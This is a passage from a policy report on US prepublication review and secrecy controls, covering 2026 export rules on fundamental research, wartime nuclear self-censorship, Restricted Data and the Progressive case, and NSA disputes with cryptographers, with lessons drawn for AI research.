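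The government has meanwhile shifted its attention from what scientists publish to whom they work with. Under the 2026 guide, universities may not use Pentagon money for fundamental research with any organization on 13 government lists, including Chinese military companies and sanctioned firms. Co-authorship alone is not a reason to refuse funding, but the Pentagon requires safeguards if a scientist's recent co-authors belong to a listed organization. Congress ordered part of this ban, and the rest comes from Pentagon memoranda. A critic could fairly object that the part based on memoranda restricts the "conduct" of research without a statute behind it, though the Pentagon could reply that declining to fund a partnership does not forbid it.

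In August 2026 the Department of War told 30 universities to audit research partners it had flagged as security threats, according to *Department of War Directs 30 Universities to Audit Foreign Research Ties* (Bennet, 2026). The department gave them until August 31 to report on their foreign collaborations and any exposure of export-controlled research, and to end "problematic partnerships". Universities that failed to comply risked losing eligibility for future federal research money. None of this amounts to manuscript review, but professors may still lose co-authors in places such as Beijing.

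### How accepting review can remove the exemption

The exemption for fundamental research depends on the freedom to publish. Under Commerce Department rules, research qualifies if scientists ordinarily publish such results and the researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication counts even if no journal accepts it.

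A researcher who agrees not to publish a paper without government approval may no longer meet this condition. Suppose a university group is developing software that lets a military drone navigate without satellite signals, and one of its doctoral students is Chinese. As long as everyone is free to publish, the work is fundamental research and the student can take part. A federal office then asks to see the draft, and the professor voluntarily promises not to publish without its approval.

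Under the State Department's rules, university research no longer counts as fundamental research once the scientists or their institution "accept other restrictions on publication" of the results. If a professor agrees to prepublication review of even one paper, any technical data they then share with a student from China could be a deemed export to that country, for which the department would refuse a licence. The professor may therefore have to take the student off the project.

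The Commerce rules are less strict. They exempt technology only "to the extent that the researchers are free to publish", so the promise could make the drone software lose its exemption there too. But under a note to the rule, research voluntarily submitted to government review still counts as intended for publication "when the research is released consistent with the prepublication review and any resulting controls". Under another note, the exemption returns once all restrictions have expired or the government has removed them. Any loss of the exemption is therefore usually temporary, and it matters only if the technology would otherwise need a licence.

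The note on voluntary review protects research once it is released, but it does not make clear whether a draft still under review is controlled. A cautious university lawyer would treat the draft as controlled until the review ended, and if the office refused permission to publish, the exemption would not come back. For a group with foreign students, a slow review could do more damage than delaying the paper, because the students might have to stop work until it ended.

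The Bureau of Industry and Security added these notes in its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). The State Department amended its definition of an export at the same time but kept its stricter wording on research, which was still in *§ 120.34* of the Code of Federal Regulations in February 2026. The two sets of rules now differ on several points that matter to a scientist with a draft paper.

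| Question | Commerce rules | State Department rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do fundamental research? | Companies as well as universities | Accredited US institutions of higher learning |
| May an author send a draft to a foreign journal referee? | Yes, if the author means it to become public on acceptance | No specific provision |
| Does a talk at an open conference count as publication? | Yes, in any country | Only if the conference is in the United States |
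| May a sponsor briefly delay a paper to protect a patent? | Yes | No stated exception |
| What happens after the government clears a paper? | The exemption applies again | The paper enters the public domain on release |

The first row matters most for AI. A company laboratory cannot use the State Department's exemption for university research, even if it works openly. It can use the Commerce exemption, but not for results it decides to keep proprietary. Much of the unpublished research at AI companies is therefore already outside the exemption, so those companies would lose little of it by accepting government review. Losing the exemption is a bigger problem for universities and for the company researchers who still publish freely.

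Research institutions tend to read the rules strictly. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California tells its staff that the exemption is unavailable if a sponsor or the government must approve publication, or if the project has accepted limits on its members' citizenship. The Commerce rules are less strict, allowing some reviews by sponsors and a federal laboratory's own system of checking its scientists' work. But the laboratory's version is easier to explain to several thousand employees, and wrongly claiming the exemption could be a crime.

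The exemption also does not cover controlled information used in a project, which stays under the ordinary rules. A student might be free to read the group's results but need a licence to read the manual for a machine that produced them.

An AI review scheme could avoid most of this problem by leaving the final decision with the author, as the Corson panel did. A researcher who sends a draft to an agency for comment, and may ignore the comments, has not clearly accepted a restriction. That argument is much weaker if the agency can block or delay publication. It would be safest for Commerce and the State Department to state in their rules that submitting a paper to an approved AI review does not end the exemption while the review is under way. Under Commerce's existing rules, a general reminder in a contract that export laws apply, or that the government may classify information, does not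 end the exemption.

### The professor who went to prison

John Reece Roth was an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee and an expert on plasmas, or electrically charged gases. In the mid-2000s he worked on an Air Force project to control the flight of military drones with plasma devices mounted on their surfaces. A small local company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, held the contract and paid the university for Roth's part of the work.

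Roth brought in two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, and let them see data from the project. He also took project material to China in 2006, although the university's export control officer had told him the work was subject to controls. In September 2008 a jury convicted him of conspiracy, wire fraud and violations of the Arms Export Control Act, and in July 2009 the judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

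On appeal, Roth argued that the data did not belong on the Munitions List and that the government should have had to prove he knew they were on it. In *United States v. Roth* (2011), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments. Prosecutors had to show that he knew his conduct was illegal, but not that he knew which entry on the list covered the data. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and Roth went to prison in early 2012.

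Roth worked with students in a university laboratory, but the work was a weapons project under a contract subject to export controls, so it was never fundamental research. The jury found that he had acted willfully, so the case offers little guidance on a computer scientist who publishes freely and misjudges a technical definition. That scientist could still face a civil penalty, which does not require proof of intent. The warning from a university official probably did Roth more harm than anything else. The official, whose job was to keep professors out of trouble, became a witness against him.

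### What the controls cost and whether they work

Licensing is slower than the Pentagon's 20-business-day target for technical papers. A 1995 executive order gives Commerce and the agencies it consults up to 90 calendar days to resolve an application or send it to the president. Reuters reported in August 2025 that applications took an average of 38 days in fiscal 2023, when Commerce denied about 2% of nearly 38,000. It said the backlog had since become the worst in more than three decades. Most of these applications concerned goods, so the average is only a rough guide to how long a foreign scientist would wait. A laboratory with ten Chinese researchers in controlled roles would also need a separate application for each of them.

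Universities bear other costs that are harder to count. The Council on Governmental Relations, an association of research universities, estimated in 2022 that new federal rules on disclosing foreign ties would cost institutions more than $50 million in the first year. Those rules are separate from export licensing, but the same offices often handle both. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) promises a universal reporting form, fewer outdated export controls and less of the overclassification that keeps experts from contributing. It also calls for automated vetting of research proposals and, where appropriate, continuous monitoring of funded projects, so the total burden may not fall.

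The greatest risk is losing researchers. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Just Security. Another count found that 38% of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 earned their first degrees in China. According to the Just Security article, strict controls would push such researchers toward foreign competitors, and China actively recruits them. These figures indicate how many researchers the country could lose, but they don't measure how many have left because of export rules. Visa policy, pay and family also affect where scientists live, and few people give a licensing rule as their reason for leaving.

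Commercial satellites offer clearer evidence of work moving abroad. In 1999 Congress placed them under the State Department's arms rules, after American companies had helped China investigate failed rocket launches. American companies lost sales, and European manufacturers responded to the rules by designing satellites that they marketed as free of American parts. China launched one in 2007. The National Research Council concluded in *Beyond "Fortress America"* (2009) that export controls designed for the Cold War were harming both American security and science. Congress loosened the satellite rules in 2013.

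Satellites are hardware, however, and buyers could switch suppliers. Whether controls on knowledge slowed a rival is much harder to establish, because nobody can observe how fast the Soviet Union or China would have advanced with freer access. The Corson panel had access to secret intelligence and still found that open science contributed little to Soviet gains, which implies that closing it would have achieved little. That finding is more than forty years old, and AI differs because a published training method can go into use within weeks, with no factory to build first. The White House strategy asserts that American research "remains open and is more secure" because of the research security measures of President Trump's first term, but gives no figures for what they prevented.

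## Nuclear physics: voluntary censorship and its successor

In 1940, American physicists set up their own prepublication review, which no statute or secrecy agreement required. Scientists had recently discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, and some feared that it could power a bomb. In 1946, Congress imposed much stricter controls on nuclear research by law.

### Szilard's campaign and Joliot's refusal

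Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, asked colleagues for secrecy years before anyone discovered fission. He hoped to find a chain reaction, in which each nuclear reaction sets off more. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves, according to Weart's *Scientists with a Secret* (1976). Leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien. They also thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind.

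News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. If a splitting nucleus released enough new neutrons, uranium could sustain a chain reaction. When Szilard pleaded for secrecy, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might soon cable a proposal to stop publication. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission himself, but did not mention secrecy. Joliot's team waited several weeks for Szilard's cable. When none came, they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

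The Columbia group had independently found the same thing and sent its papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, in mid-March. Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, then argued for holding them back. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to delay publication. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal to Paris. Authors would keep submitting papers to journals, so that the date of receipt would prove who had been first, but the journals would not print them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promptly agreed to help.

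Joliot's team debated the cable at length. They thought a bomb was many years away, and Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. They also needed money to develop nuclear power and might not get it if someone else published first. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and they doubted that every laboratory would keep to it. An American news release had wrongly said that a Washington laboratory had beaten them to their discovery, so the secret seemed to be out already. Joliot cabled back, "my opinion is to publish now." Columbia then gave up and released its papers too.

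The next French paper, published on April 22, 1939, estimated how many neutrons each fission releases. Weart credits it with setting off official research programs in Britain and Germany, where three physicists wrote to government ministries about uranium. Joliot's refusal therefore did harm, but his agreement would probably have gained only a few months. Two groups had found the neutrons within weeks of each other, and German chemists had discovered fission.

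### How the Breit committee worked

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to act. At its meeting in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that physicists censor themselves if they thought it necessary. Szilard had already withheld his own paper on how to build a nuclear reactor, and he persuaded a few others to do the same. One was Louis Turner of Princeton, who had predicted that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that would also undergo fission.

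On June 15, 1940, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley announcing the discovery of element 93, now called neptunium. Producing this element was the first step in the process Turner had described in his withheld paper. McMillan and Abelson had not seen the connection with fission, so asking them to use their own judgment would not have helped. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

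Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already proposed a censorship committee to the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences. The council set up a "Reference Committee" under Luther Eisenhart to cover all fields of military interest, with Breit in charge of a subcommittee on uranium. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the government's official account of the bomb project, describes the procedure.

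An editor unsure whether to print a paper on fission sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through Eisenhart. Breit usually mailed it to all the members of his subcommittee, who included Fermi's colleague George Pegram and Szilard's friend Eugene Wigner. They decided whether it should appear, and Breit told the editor. If they judged it sensitive, the journal held it back and only a limited number of researchers received copies; otherwise, the journal could print it as usual.

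Breit told authors he expected to publish their papers eventually, with the original date and an acknowledgment of their public spirit. Szilard had also wanted to pay young physicists extra, because those without an established reputation would lose more by not publishing. He had already persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was in proof.

The promise held for the most famous of the withheld papers, the first report on plutonium. The *Physical Review* received Seaborg, McMillan, Kennedy and colleagues' letter, *Radioactive Element 94 from Deuterons on Uranium* (1946), on January 28, 1941. It printed the letter in April 1946, with a note giving the date of receipt and explaining that the letter "was voluntarily withheld from publication until the end of the war." Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

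The release went less smoothly. Breit's system had a clear procedure for withholding a paper but none for deciding when to release it. John Tate, the journal's editor, had 18 withheld letters and articles ready in March 1946, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). The government had publicly described plutonium seven months earlier, in Smyth's report. Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, told Tate that further delay would do "actual harm" to research, but advised him to check with others because of "spy scare hysteria." Richard Tolman, who had led the bomb project's work on declassification, replied that the papers belonged to their authors and that nobody had a legal duty to consult anyone. He still thought it prudent to ask, in case something in them broke the Espionage Act.

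### Why physicists cooperated in 1940

Smyth called the arrangement "very successful" and congratulated scientists on their complete cooperation. It succeeded partly because so many physicists joined wartime military projects that the committee soon had almost no papers left to review.

The war also changed physicists' minds. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. By June 1940 German troops were chasing the remains of the French army, and many of the physicists involved had fled fascist governments themselves. The proposal now came from a member of the National Academy with the backing of its research council, whereas in 1939 it had come from a man without a job. American physicists no longer had to worry about Joliot publishing first, either.

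The small size of the field helped at least as much. Few laboratories had the equipment for fission experiments, and nearly every important American physics paper passed through Tate's office, so one cooperative editor could stop most of them. The reviewers were leading physicists who could see why a paper mattered, and they needed no clearance to read it. AI research has no equivalent of Tate, because a researcher can post a paper online before any editor has seen it.

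### Did withheld graphite results stop a German reactor?

The best-known argument that this secrecy worked concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on ordinary uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. Graphite was cheap and plentiful, but nobody knew how many neutrons it absorbed. The main alternative, heavy water, was extremely scarce.

In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it very small. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the number secret, and Fermi lost his temper. Pegram eventually sided with Szilard, and Fermi complied. In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured neutron absorption in graphite and got a much higher figure. Germany's uranium project relied on heavy water and never obtained enough. Weart argues that if Columbia had published its number, "the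 course of World War II might conceivably have been changed."

In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reject the idea that a German mistake decided the matter. They recalculated the wartime measurements of neutron absorption in graphite using modern values.

| Estimate for pure carbon | Absorption, in millibarns |
|---|---|
| Werner Heisenberg's theoretical prediction, 1939 | 3.0 |
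| Anderson and Fermi's secret measurement, April 1940 | 3.0 |
| Bothe and Jensen's measurement, January 1941 | 7.5, give or take 1 |
| Repeat measurement by the American project, 1942 | 4.9 |
| Modern calculation by Park and colleagues | 3.15 |

Fermi's number was close to the truth, but Park and colleagues think he almost certainly reached it through errors that happened to cancel out. Bothe's was too high mainly because his graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, and his method of measuring impurities did not detect it. Like Fermi, he also used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons. The Americans encountered the same puzzle about missing boron in the same month.

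If Bothe had been able to read Fermi's result, he might have suspected his graphite. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within a few months. In its February 1942 report on the project, the German army acknowledged the impurity but still rejected graphite, because making anything purer seemed "practically impossible." The Americans solved the problem by making graphite from an exceptionally pure Pennsylvania petroleum coke. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had ended in January 1940, before Fermi made his measurement, and its steel industry was desperately short of coke of every kind.

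This is a strong case that materials mattered more than the secret, but it does not quite settle what Germany would have done in 1940, when the war was going well, if its physicists had read that their rivals were confident about graphite. After the war, a Siemens manager claimed that the company could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. But a reactor needed hundreds of tons, so the secret probably made little difference. Germany's failure to build a bomb also does not show that Allied secrecy worked in general. As Wellerstein (2013) points out in *What Did the Nazis Know About the Manhattan Project?*, German officials may have learned something and not believed it, or not passed it to the right people.

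Secrecy also kept useful results from people on the same side. Joliot's colleagues escaped to Britain in 1940 still committed to heavy water, and British researchers followed their lead and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice. Weart thinks Fermi's carbon measurement could have led them to reconsider. In Germany, the army circulated reports only to those it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned directly that Hanle had found the boron.

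### What the Soviet Union learned

Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, noticed that recent American, British and German journals no longer mentioned fission. He correctly concluded that those countries were working on it in secret. In April 1942 he wrote to Joseph Stalin to urge a Soviet program, as Pais (1990) recounts in *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*. Readers of Time could have noticed something similar in the early 1940s, when the magazine reported that American scientific publications had adopted "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice.

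It is unclear how much Flerov's letter mattered. A veteran of the Soviet project thought it may have played some role, while The New York Review of Books doubted whether it made a difference by itself. Soviet intelligence had better sources. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian said that a British government report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941. Nobody acted on it at first. German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942, after he received separate information about German work.

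Still, Flerov was able to learn that a secret existed just by noticing in a library that papers on fission had stopped appearing. Reviewers could have made their absence less obvious by clearing more harmless papers on fission, but few physicists were still writing any. An AI company that abruptly stopped publishing on one subject would give its rivals the same kind of hint.

Open papers could also reveal more than their authors expected. Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, published a calculation about chain reactions after wondering whether he should. He and Otto Frisch later built on it in a secret memorandum that persuaded the British government to investigate a bomb. Two Soviet physicists who had not seen the memorandum used the published paper to make a similar calculation.

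The most damaging leaks came from people inside the project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory in New Mexico, as part of a British team. He gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists were under pressure to work quickly, so they based their first bomb, tested in August 1949, on that design. Holloway believes Soviet physics was already strong enough for them to have succeeded without spies, though more slowly.

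Theodore Hall, an American physicist, first approached Soviet agents in 1944, when he was 19. He separately passed on information about the same bomb, which let Moscow check what Fuchs was saying. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him. The main evidence against him came from decoded Soviet cables, and the government did not want to reveal in court that it could read them.

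Fuchs confessed in January 1950. American officials worried that he had also given away the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (Holloway, 1996) reports that the early American ideas he had passed on were wrong, and that Soviet scientists pursued them in vain until 1954. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, told Pais just after the arrest that he hoped Fuchs had told the Russians everything he knew about the hydrogen bomb, since that would set them back several years.

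Prepublication review could no more have stopped Fuchs or Hall than it stopped Philip Agee.

### Restricted Data

In August 1946 Congress replaced the voluntary arrangements for nuclear research with the first Atomic Energy Act, which created a legal category called Restricted Data. Congress revised the category in 1954, when it opened nuclear power to private companies. Under the 1954 Act, Restricted Data covers all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear materials that fuel them, and the use of those materials to produce energy. The only exceptions are data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category.

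This is the "born secret" category. Its definition depends only on the subject, so no official has to decide that release would do damage. Suppose a chemist with no government contract works out a better way to produce bomb material. On the government's reading of the Act, her notes are secret as soon as she writes them. She may not know this, and she could commit a crime by publishing them. The Act also lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop her.

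Physicists objected to this idea even before the first Act passed. In early 1946 a group of them submitted a book on fission to McGraw-Hill. They insisted that any physicist in the world could work out its contents from Smyth's report and recent journals, according to Physics Today's *A Tale of Openness and Secrecy*. A law that controls a subject wherever it appears can cover conclusions that outsiders reach from public facts. To suppress such a conclusion, the government may have to confirm that it is right.

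The Atomic Energy Commission, which enforced the new law, usually got its way without a trial. In 1950, *Scientific American* had already begun printing an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, when the commission objected to some passages. The magazine cut them. It also had 3,000 printed copies burned, with the approval of the commission's security officers, according to the history website Bunk.

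### *United States v. The Progressive*

In 1979 a smaller magazine refused to comply. *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had never held a security clearance for nuclear weapons work, but he had read public sources, toured weapons factories and interviewed people in the industry. He wanted to show that official secrecy kept citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons without protecting much. When the magazine sent material to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, the department replied that the material contained Restricted Data and asked the editors not to publish it.

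The editors refused, and the government sued. In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order and then a preliminary injunction, a rare exception to the rule against prior restraint. Warren accepted that the article was not a complete guide to building a bomb, but he thought it could help a country get one sooner. He also thought that a mistaken ruling for the magazine could be irreversible. He relied in part on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly authorized injunctions. The government had no such provision to rely on when it tried to stop publication of the Pentagon Papers.

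The secrecy rules made the case difficult to fight. The government filed part of its evidence under seal, and the magazine's lawyers needed security clearances to read it. Morland and the editors declined clearances, so their lawyers could not discuss that evidence with them. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report on weapons design on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where it had been since officials declassified it by mistake. Warren kept the injunction in place despite the discovery.

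Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons, then set out similar ideas in a letter to a senator and sent copies to several newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection*, a local daily, printed the letter on September 16. The government dropped its case the next day, about six months after Warren's first order, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. There is no public evidence that the article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb, though a government that had used it would be unlikely to say so.

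The appeals court had heard arguments days before Hansen's letter appeared, and it dismissed the case without deciding whether Warren was right. No higher court has since ruled on whether the government may stop a private citizen from publishing Restricted Data he worked out himself.

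## Cryptographers and the National Security Agency, 1975 to 2000

Congress never passed a law like the Atomic Energy Act for cryptography, the science of codes and ciphers. For decades it had little reason to, because almost everyone doing serious cryptography in the United States worked for the government. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University ended that near-monopoly with their paper *New Directions in Cryptography*.

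Before then, two people who wanted to write to each other in cipher had to exchange a secret key beforehand, perhaps by courier. Diffie and Hellman showed how two strangers could agree on a key over a line that someone else was tapping. They also proposed "public-key" ciphers, which use a pair of keys. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the owner of the private key can unlock it. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical cipher of this kind, now known as RSA. Its security depends on how hard it is to find the prime factors of a very large number.

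The NSA has to protect American communications and read those of other countries. In *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, an appendix to the Corson panel's report, Wallerstein (1982) explained why open research worried the agency. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers it couldn't break, or learn that their existing ones were weak. They might also find ways to attack American codes, which stay in use for decades. Some American equipment in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was working on machines meant to last until 2030. But Wallerstein saw that American business was coming to depend on electronic messages that foreign agents could tamper with, so too much secrecy might also harm national security.

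### Grants and the Meyer letter

The first disputes were about research funding. In June 1975 a researcher who worked with the NSA told the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American university science, that only the NSA could legally fund research on cryptography. The foundation's lawyers found no such law. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the foundation and suggested that a presidential directive gave the agency control of the field, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The foundation had already checked for such a directive, too. It agreed to send the agency grant proposals for technical comment, but its program officer refused to accept secret reviews that said, in effect, "Don't support this but I can't tell you why."

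Reviewing grant proposals did the NSA little good in the most important case. It approved an application from Rivest, who used the money to develop RSA. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine, the proposal's wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat." Rivest himself may not have known where the work would lead.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, wrote to the institute, which had published Hellman's papers. He warned that the institute and its authors might be breaking the arms export rules (ITAR) by publishing on encryption. The rules listed cryptographic devices as munitions and controlled technical data about them. Meyer wrote that "these modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect." He gave only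 his home address, but reporters at *Science* learned that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had written on his own initiative.

Hellman was due to speak at one of the institute's conferences that October with two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig. Hoping to avoid a quarrel, he had already asked NSA staff which subjects to leave alone, but they would not tell him. Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, concluded that publishing was legal. He told Hellman that the university would defend him if he were prosecuted but could not keep him out of jail if he were convicted. Schwartz advised against letting the students present, since a long court case would hurt them more than a tenured professor. They stood on the stage while Hellman gave their papers, and the government took no action.

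In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the president's science adviser that Meyer's reading of the rules would not survive in court. The office found ITAR unconstitutional insofar as it restrained private scientists from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. It added that prepublication review might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. Officials kept this opinion from the public for almost two years, while researchers remained unsure whether they needed a licence to give a talk.

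### Two secrecy orders

Patent law gave the agency more control. Anyone who applies for an American patent must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep that description secret. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) and the patent office's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026) describe the procedure.

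Staff at the patent office first screen each application against a list of sensitive subjects. The current list is classified, and the latest public one dates from 1971 and includes solar generators and inflatable boats. If an application looks sensitive, the office refers it to the defense agencies most likely to be concerned. If the head of one of those agencies believes that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order and has no power to weigh the agency's reasons.

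Once a secrecy order is issued, neither the inventor nor anyone else who knows of the invention may disclose it. Breaking the order can bring a $10,000 fine, two years in prison and the loss of the patent. Some orders mainly prevent unlawful exports and leave the inventor fairly free to use the idea within the United States, while others require the same handling as classified papers. Examiners continue to review the application but do not grant a patent while the order is in force. An order lasts one year, and the agency can renew it every year without limit.

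An inventor can petition for release from a secrecy order, but the patent office sends the petition to the defense agency to decide. After a refusal, the inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and can claim compensation. The House committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real." It counted 29 claims since 1945, compared with more than 41,000 orders that the armed services' patent board had requested. As of 1980, no court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified.

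In April 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on his patent application for a device to encrypt computer data. The order gave no reason and no end date. Carl Nicolai and three other inventors in Seattle received one for a cheap scrambler that would keep radio conversations private. Both cases drew protests and much press coverage. The government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

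Admiral Bobby Inman, who had become the NSA's director the previous summer, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error. Middle managers had asked for it although the material was already in print, and the agency had no procedure for challenging such requests. Inman then set up a board of senior staff to check them. Its members disagreed about Nicolai's scrambler, and Inman chose secrecy because he thought the agency should "err on the side of national security." Today's classification order requires officials who have significant doubt about the need for secrecy to leave the information unclassified. Nicolai's case is more worrying than Davida's because the error came from a rule for settling doubtful cases, so more careful staff would have made it too.

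By 1980 the NSA had cut its secrecy orders to seven. Six covered cipher inventions from the 1930s, four of them by William Friedman, the leading American cryptologist of his day. Inman told the House committee that this "brilliant work" still needed protection. The patent office granted one of Friedman's patents in August 2000, 67 years after he applied and long after his death.

### How many orders are in force

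The number of orders across all agencies has grown. The first five rows below come from patent office data that Aftergood published in *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The last row comes from *Your patent sucks* by Hansen (2026), a patent attorney, who gave no total for new orders.

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year's end | New orders | New orders on private inventors | Orders lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
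| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 | 8 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 | 0 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 | 6 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 | 27 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 | 40 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | – | 18 | – |

The Navy and Air Force requested most of the new secrecy orders in 2024. The NSA requested two, its first in the five years Aftergood covers. Most orders cover inventions that the government owns or paid for. Private inventors, whom officials call "John Does", received an average of about 15 a year between 2020 and 2024, according to Nestor.

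Even in 2024, the government lifted fewer than 1% of the invention secrecy orders in force at the start of the year. Some of these inventions may well deserve decades of secrecy, but an agency can renew an order by issuing a notice, while an inventor who wants it lifted must persuade that same agency, often without knowing its objection. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) pointed out that the government has not released its current criteria, so outsiders cannot tell what the orders cover.

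The Act has a large gap, because it applies only to people who seek patents. Inman himself said that if Davida had sent his work to a journal, there would have been "no question of a secrecy order." An AI company can likewise avoid the Act by publishing a training method without seeking a patent, or by keeping it a trade secret.

### Inman looks for a law

Inman wanted to close that gap. In October 1978, in the first press interview by any NSA director, he told *Science* he would like authority similar to what the Atomic Energy Act gives the government over nuclear secrets. In a speech the following January, he said that restrictions should cover only "a central core of critical cryptologic information", and that the government should have to justify them to a judge and compensate people who lost money. These terms were more generous to authors than the Pentagon's current rules for its own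 staff, under which the author has to go to court.

He could not get his bill passed. The NSA history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes describes it as "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted fewer Pentagon limits on trade and President Jimmy Carter's administration cared about academic freedom. Hellman also thought a ban on publishing would achieve little, since researchers who could not publish a paper would give a hundred talks about it.

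The NSA turned again to research grants. In August 1980 the science foundation told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his proposed research. Inman then telephoned him to say that the NSA wanted to fund the work itself. Inman told *Science* that the proposal was simply a good one for starting a new program. According to Wallerstein, however, the agency had told the foundation that publishing the results openly would seriously harm national security. Adleman refused the money because he feared that the NSA would classify his results.

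The foundation gave him a full grant in December, on the new condition that he report anything that might need classification and hold off publishing for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected when the foundation proposed the same wording for Rivest, saying it already sent all its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. The two sides eventually agreed on different language, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981, more than a year after the NSA first raised its concerns. Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, compared the episode to the loss of freedom that physicists had experienced with Los Alamos.

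### The voluntary scheme of 1981

With no prospect of a law, Inman turned to persuasion. At his urging, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 with funding from the National Science Foundation. Its nine members included university administrators, the NSA's general counsel, Davida, and mathematicians and computer scientists chosen by their professional societies.

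The members had no security clearances, so the NSA could not show them why open research was dangerous. Its lawyer asked them to take the danger on faith, at least provisionally. In May 1980 they voted 7 to 1 to consider a system of prior restraint, without yet deciding whether they wanted one. An editor of the journal *Cryptologia* complained that few of them knew anything about cryptology. By mid-September the House committee found that nobody had given the members the Justice Department's opinion on export rules, which other parties to the talks had known about for two years.

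The group first considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because it had no way to judge how much secrecy the country needed. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial. The NSA would decide which subjects to cover after consulting the professional societies, then invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would reply promptly with any changes, cuts or delays it wanted, and explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, but authors and journals would be free to ignore the result.

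Only Davida dissented. He argued that in computer science an abstract idea can become a working machine very quickly, so nobody could separate basic research from practical code-making. He also expected a voluntary system to become compulsory.

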